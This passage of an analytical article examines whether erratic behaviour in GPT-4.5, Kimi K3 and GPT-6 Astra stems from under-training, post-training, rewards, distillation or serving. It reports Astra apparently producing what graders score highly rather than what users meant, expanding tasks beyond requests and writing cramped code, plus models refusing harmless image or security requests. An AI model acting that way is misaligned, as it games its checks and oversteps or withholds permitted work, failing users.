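| PersonQA, right answers | 28% | 55% | 78% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 52% | 20% | 19% |
| Obeys the developer's instructions over the user's | 68% | 78% | 76% |
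| As a maths tutor, keeps the answer from the student | 33% | 95% | 77% |
| Keeps a password secret | 85% | 100% | 92% |
| Accepts harmless requests that include a picture | 48% | 96% | 31% |

On PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts, GPT-4.5 got nearly three times as many right as GPT-4o and made up far fewer answers. This seems to point away from under-training, since a large model trained on too little text should miss rare facts, but it does not rule under-training out. A larger model also has more room for facts, so it could recall more than a smaller one and still recall less than it would have after more training.

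The two PersonQA figures for each model add up to less than 100 per cent, presumably because a model can also decline to answer. If so, GPT-4o declined 20 per cent of the questions, o1 declined 25 per cent and GPT-4.5 only 3 per cent. GPT-4.5 failed to answer 22 per cent of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 19 per cent, so 86 per cent of its failures were false answers, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-4o and 44 per cent for o1. GPT-4.5 gave fewer false answers overall because it knew more, but it was the most likely of the three to guess when it didn't know. Models learn to decline mostly in post-training, so more pre-training text would not have been the obvious remedy.

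GPT-4.5 scored between the other two models on the instruction tests. OpenAI had trained it on examples of conflicting instructions, so these scores partly reflect that training. It refused harmless requests with images more often than either of the others, which post-training can also cause.

Users didn't find GPT-4.5 especially erratic. *GPT-4.5*, a review published in the Interconnects newsletter the week of the release, describes the model as slow, very expensive and only average at code and technical work, with improvements that were hard to notice. Most people in informal polls preferred GPT-4o's writing, but the reviewer planned to keep using GPT-4.5 "for reliability".

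The review also gives a reason why a smaller model might be nicer to use. A company can test changes to a small model much faster, so it can complete more rounds of post-training in the same time. On this account, GPT-4.5's size hurt its behaviour by slowing down post-training, not by leaving it with too few training tokens.

### Estimates of GPT-4.5's size

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or token count. Interconnects guesses that the model has 5 to 7 trillion parameters, with about 600 billion active, but warns that the guess uses no leaked information and has large error bars. The guess starts from GPT-4, which is thought to have over a trillion parameters, about 200 billion of them active. It assumes that GPT-4.5 took ten times the compute, from five times the parameters and twice the text.

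If GPT-4.5 had five times as many parameters as GPT-4 and was trained on twice as much text, it had 0.4 times as many tokens per parameter. That would make it less heavily trained for its size than GPT-4, but whether it was under-trained depends on GPT-4's ratio, which is also secret.

The estimate isn't quite consistent, however. Five times GPT-4's 200 billion active parameters would be a trillion, but 600 billion is only three times as many. Since compute depends on active parameters, a threefold increase would need 3.3 times the text to reach ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 would then have had about 1.1 times as many tokens per active parameter as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was therefore either much less heavily trained than GPT-4 or slightly more so, depending on whether one uses the fivefold or the threefold increase.

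At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 billion active parameters would train on 12 trillion tokens. Developers of open models were already training on about 15 trillion in 2024. These figures give no reason to expect a severe shortage of text, though one is possible.

### What the pre-training loss can rule out

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers use such figures to agree on safety standards. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, who also led the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later.

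The loss is therefore useful for separating the two stages. The table uses figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The last column is an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss of 0.904 means that the model gave the true next token a geometric mean probability of about 40.5 per cent, and a loss of 0.876 means about 41.6 per cent. GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four, but both reasoning models were more capable. Loss did not track capability among Anthropic's models either. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

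GPT-4o and o1 also had the same loss, but o1 withheld the maths answer from the student 95 per cent of the time and GPT-4o only 33 per cent. Post-training, and the reasoning it taught o1 to do, probably produced most of that difference. Too little pre-training would not explain why GPT-4o gave away the answer so much more often than o1.

We can't tell from GPT-4.5's loss whether it was trained on the right number of tokens for its size, because an under-trained model can have a low loss if it is large enough, as Gopher did. To estimate the ratio of tokens to parameters from the loss, we would also need to know the compute, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, regrets that OpenAI didn't plot its losses against compute. He also notes that OpenAI measured the losses on held-out code, which makes them a poor guide to other abilities, such as how much a model knows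 about people or how well it writes.

### Kimi K3: a known size without a token count

Moonshot discloses more about K3. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that routes each token to 16 of its 896 experts, plus two that it always uses.

The card's list of specifications has no token count, and neither does *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's account of Moonshot's report. People outside the company therefore can't compute K3's ratio, but they can work out the token count below which K3 would count as under-trained.

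| If pre-training used | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 trillion tokens | 20 | 0.7 |
| 15.5 trillion tokens | 149 | 5.5 |
| 30 trillion tokens | 288 | 11 |
| 56 trillion tokens | 538 | 20 |

The second row is the amount of text Moonshot used for K3's predecessor, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). By active parameters, K3 would be under-trained only if Moonshot had used less than a seventh as much, which is hard to believe of a company trying to build a better model. By total parameters, K3 would be under-trained unless Moonshot had used more than 56 trillion tokens, well above the 36 trillion of Qwen3. So K3 is almost certainly over-trained by one count and probably under-trained by the other, and the 20-to-1 rule comes from dense models anyway. (One outside analyst thought K3 very likely over-trained, going by active parameters.)

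K3 is probably *less* over-trained than K2 was. To match K2's 484 tokens per active parameter, K3 would have needed 50 trillion tokens.

Within hours of its launch, K3 reached the top of WebDev Arena, where people compare models' web pages without knowing which model made them. But early reviewers found it excellent at some tasks and much weaker at others. They also found that it was slow and used many tokens, and they suspected that its benchmark scores, all obtained at the highest effort setting, overstated its performance in ordinary use.

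Moonshot's post-training could produce this sort of unevenness. The company trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding tasks) and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into K3. A distilled model should do best where its teachers were strong and it had many training examples. Reviewers also suspected that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. One suggested that K3 seemed weak at computer security because Claude often refuses such tasks, which would have left few good answers to copy. But another tester rated K3's security skills level with GPT-5.5's, so it isn't clear that K3 was weak in this area.

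Rounding the weights is a less likely cause. Moonshot distributes K3 in a 4-bit format, but SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* notes that the company trained the model in that format from the start of supervised fine-tuning, so the model could adapt to it. How a host runs the model could still matter. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers at launch because demand was so high, and anyone has since been able to run the weights on any of several serving programs, so two people complaining about "K3" may have used rather different set-ups.

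### Astra's 35-hour programming run

The most detailed complaint about a recent model is *Astra for Coding*, by the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026). It describes a weekend experiment in which he asked GPT-6 Astra to build a version of Python with virtual threads and different rules for where a variable applies. He left the model unsupervised and let it choose how to work, keep its own notes and start other agents to do parts of the job.

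He stopped it after 35 hours. By then the agents had exchanged about 1,400 messages, made 79 commits (saved sets of changes) and added 75,000 lines of code, at a cost of about $1,200. Ronacher found nothing of value in the result. (He puts the token use at about 4 billion in one place and about 1 billion in another. The cost fits the smaller figure better.)

The code was hard to read. Astra edits files and runs checks by writing small throwaway programs, and it crammed several statements onto each line of these and used hardly any spaces. It then used the same style in code meant to be kept, especially tests. Ronacher reformatted two of the tests in the normal way and found that the cramped versions used 10 per cent fewer tokens. Astra also referred to functions by unexplained numbers, so a reader would have to find out what item 6 or item 8 in a list was.

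The plan deteriorated too. Task names began as 1, 2 and 3 and ended up as names like "8b2c2b3". By the time Ronacher stopped the run, other parts of the program were using a function that Astra had first written for tests.

Ronacher suspects that the rewards used in reinforcement learning are to blame. If OpenAI rewards a model for finishing long tasks and using few tokens, and hardly penalises ugly code, training will produce a model that persists at tasks and writes code that is very hard to read. The 10 per cent saving in tokens fits this explanation well, since a shortage of pre-training text would not be particularly likely to make a model use fewer tokens.

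This is still only a suspicion. Ronacher doesn't know what OpenAI rewards, and he calls his own way of prompting the model "stupid". Accumulated errors may also explain part of the failure. Astra spent 35 hours working from its own notes and code, so small early mistakes would have affected everything after them. They can't explain all of it, because Ronacher saw the same style of code in ordinary programming with Astra. He had also run similar experiments with earlier models, which usually stopped sooner and left imperfect but understandable software. But he did not give those models the same task, so the comparison is loose.

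He describes no failures like those seen in severely under-trained models, such as repetitive loops or drift into unrelated text. Astra stuck to its task for far longer than he wanted.

### Does Astra understand what users want?

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major models in his newsletter, describes it as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom" in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user meant, and that it tends to expand a task beyond what the user asked for. In his view, it is very good at producing what an AI grader would score highly, whether or not the user wanted that. He reports that most of the reactions he collected were negative.

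OpenAI partly agreed. When announcing the model, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more work to do on "making the models nice to work with" and would prioritise this in later releases.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In results quoted by Mowshowitz, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave 6.2 Astra 37.6 per cent on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 9.3 per cent. When OpenAI announced the original Astra two months earlier, in *GPT-6 Astra*, it called the model its best aligned with human intentions and reported marked progress in understanding what users want.

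These results conflict less than they seem to. SemiAnalysis says that much of Astra's lead came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. A grader can check both of those fairly easily. Mowshowitz's complaint is about guessing an unstated intention, for which there is often no agreed right answer to check against. A model could improve a great deal at the first and get worse at the second, particularly if its developer trained it against graders. (It also still failed on more than 60 per cent of the alignment score, so even the favourable result leaves plenty of room for complaints.)

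Mowshowitz gathered reactions in the days after a release, and people with a grievance may be more likely to post. Users also chose their own tasks, so their posts can't establish a failure rate.

Poor pre-training seems an unlikely cause. OpenAI's loss chart covers models up to 6.2 Astra, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the company's losses fell especially fast in 2026. Losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and have since dropped below 0.8. As with GPT-4.5, the losses don't show how many tokens Astra was trained on relative to its size.

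### Guessing a model's size from its price

OpenAI hasn't published Astra's size either, so outsiders look for clues. The most obvious is the price, because a model with more active parameters costs more to run and its owner will probably charge more for it.

GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The table compares it with four other models, assuming that price is proportional to active parameters. The prices for those four are the companies' list prices (for GPT-4o, the August 2024 price), and the sizes come from Moonshot for K3 and from Interconnects for the rest.

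| Yardstick | Price per million tokens written | Active parameters | Implied active parameters of Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 104 billion (published) | 347 billion |
| GPT-4o | $10 | 60 billion (rumour) | 300 billion |
| GPT-4.5 | $150 | 600 billion (guess) | 200 billion |
| GPT-4 | $60 | 200 billion (guess) | 167 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of two. The range is much wider with the prices for tokens read, because GPT-4's launch price of $30 would imply that Astra has only 67 billion parameters. Prices also depend on things other than size. OpenAI charged twice as much for the version of GPT-4 that accepted longer prompts. Eight months after GPT-4, it sold GPT-4 Turbo for half as much per token written. Newer chips are cheaper to run per operation, and a company can cut its profit to win customers.

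More careful estimates subtract an assumed profit from the price and work out how large a model the remaining money could run on known hardware. One such estimate puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 650 billion active parameters, based on an assumed gross margin of about 80 per cent. If the margin were 60 per cent, the company would spend 40 cents of each dollar on running the model instead of 20, and the same price would imply a model about twice as large. Another commentator doubted that Anthropic's prices could reveal more than the relative sizes of its models.

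K3 is one of the few models for which an outside estimate of size can be checked. Before Moonshot published the number, the analyst behind the Opus estimate used the announced total and the number of experts to estimate that K3 had about 65 billion active parameters. The true figure was 104 billion, 60 per cent higher, because the experts that K3 always uses are very large. He had far more information about K3 than anyone has about Astra.

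Errors of this size matter a great deal for the diagnosis of under-training. From C = 6ND, the number of tokens is C/6N, and so

tokens per parameter = D/N = C/(6N²)

If compute is fixed, an estimate of N that is twice the true value gives a ratio a quarter of the true value. To illustrate, we can use the highest and lowest sizes for Astra in the table above, with two assumed amounts of pre-training compute.

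| Pre-training compute | Ratio if N is 167 billion | Ratio if N is 347 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 598 | 138 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 60 | 14 |

One combination makes Astra under-trained by the 20-to-1 rule and the others make it over-trained, in one case thirtyfold. (The compute figures are made up.)

Estimates of compute are also uncertain. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic trained most of the models it released that year with no more than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) discusses this statement in *backslashN's Shortform* and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which leaves even less for pre-training. Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates model sizes, replied that "most" allows for exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

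If outsiders estimated the models' size correctly but their training compute too high, they will have overestimated the number of tokens, and the models are closer to being under-trained than people thought. If they worked out the size from the compute, they probably overestimated both the size and the number of tokens. Some work out the size by assuming that the developer trained the model on the compute-optimal number of tokens. That may give a sensible estimate of the size, but nobody can use it to judge whether the model is under-trained, because they have already assumed that it isn't.

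### Other causes of erratic behaviour

Without a model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D), the only way to diagnose it is from its behaviour. Several faults in training or serving can make a model erratic, but they don't all cause the same symptoms.

| Possible cause | What users should see | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tokens for the model's size | Gaps in rare facts, and with severe under-training, repetition when knowledge runs out | Train further on fresh text and see whether the fault fades |
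| Too little post-training | Knows the answer but ignores the format, misreads the request or guesses instead of declining | Fine-tune the same base model on more examples |
| Flawed rewards | Does very well on whatever a grader can check and badly on what it can't; persists with the wrong goal | Change the reward and repeat the reinforcement learning |
| Distillation | The teacher's style without its knowledge; uneven skills that follow the teacher's examples | Compare with a student trained on other examples |
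| Faulty serving | Sudden changes, or different behaviour from the same weights at different hosts | Run the same prompts on a correct set-up |

Faulty serving is worth ruling out first because it is the easiest cause to test. A chat model is trained on conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, with special markers between speakers' turns. If the host's software gets a marker wrong, the input no longer matches the format used in post-training, and even a good model may ramble or fail to stop. Rounding the model's numbers more coarsely than the developer intended can do similar damage. Neither fault depends on how long the developer trained the model, and the host can fix both in an afternoon.

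GPT-4.5's tendency to guess and the reviewer's idea that its size slowed post-training both fit the second row best. The model's strong recall of facts counts against the first row. Astra best fits the third row, since both Ronacher and Mowshowitz describe a model that pursues what a grader would reward, and SemiAnalysis found Astra far ahead on behaviour that a grader can check. Altman's admission is too general to show whether the second or third row applies.

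K3's behaviour is harder to explain. Its unevenness suggests distillation, but users would see much the same thing if reinforcement learning had covered some kinds of task and missed others, or if the servers were strained in the first weeks. The causes can also combine, since a flawed reward may be especially likely to distort the behaviour of a model with too little post-training.

The table is also limited because its first row describes base models. Post-training can hide the symptoms of under-training, for example by teaching a model to decline questions about rare facts. It can also produce similar symptoms on its own, as with Phi-4-reasoning's loops. Someone who sees only the finished chatbot would then blame the wrong stage of training.

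K3's weights are public, so outsiders can run some of these tests on it, such as comparing hosts or fine-tuning it on more examples. Testing whether it was trained on too few tokens would take much more compute. Training it on another trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than all of Gopher's pre-training, and would require a copy of the model from before its post-training. OpenAI could settle the question for GPT-4.5 and Astra at no cost by publishing two numbers.
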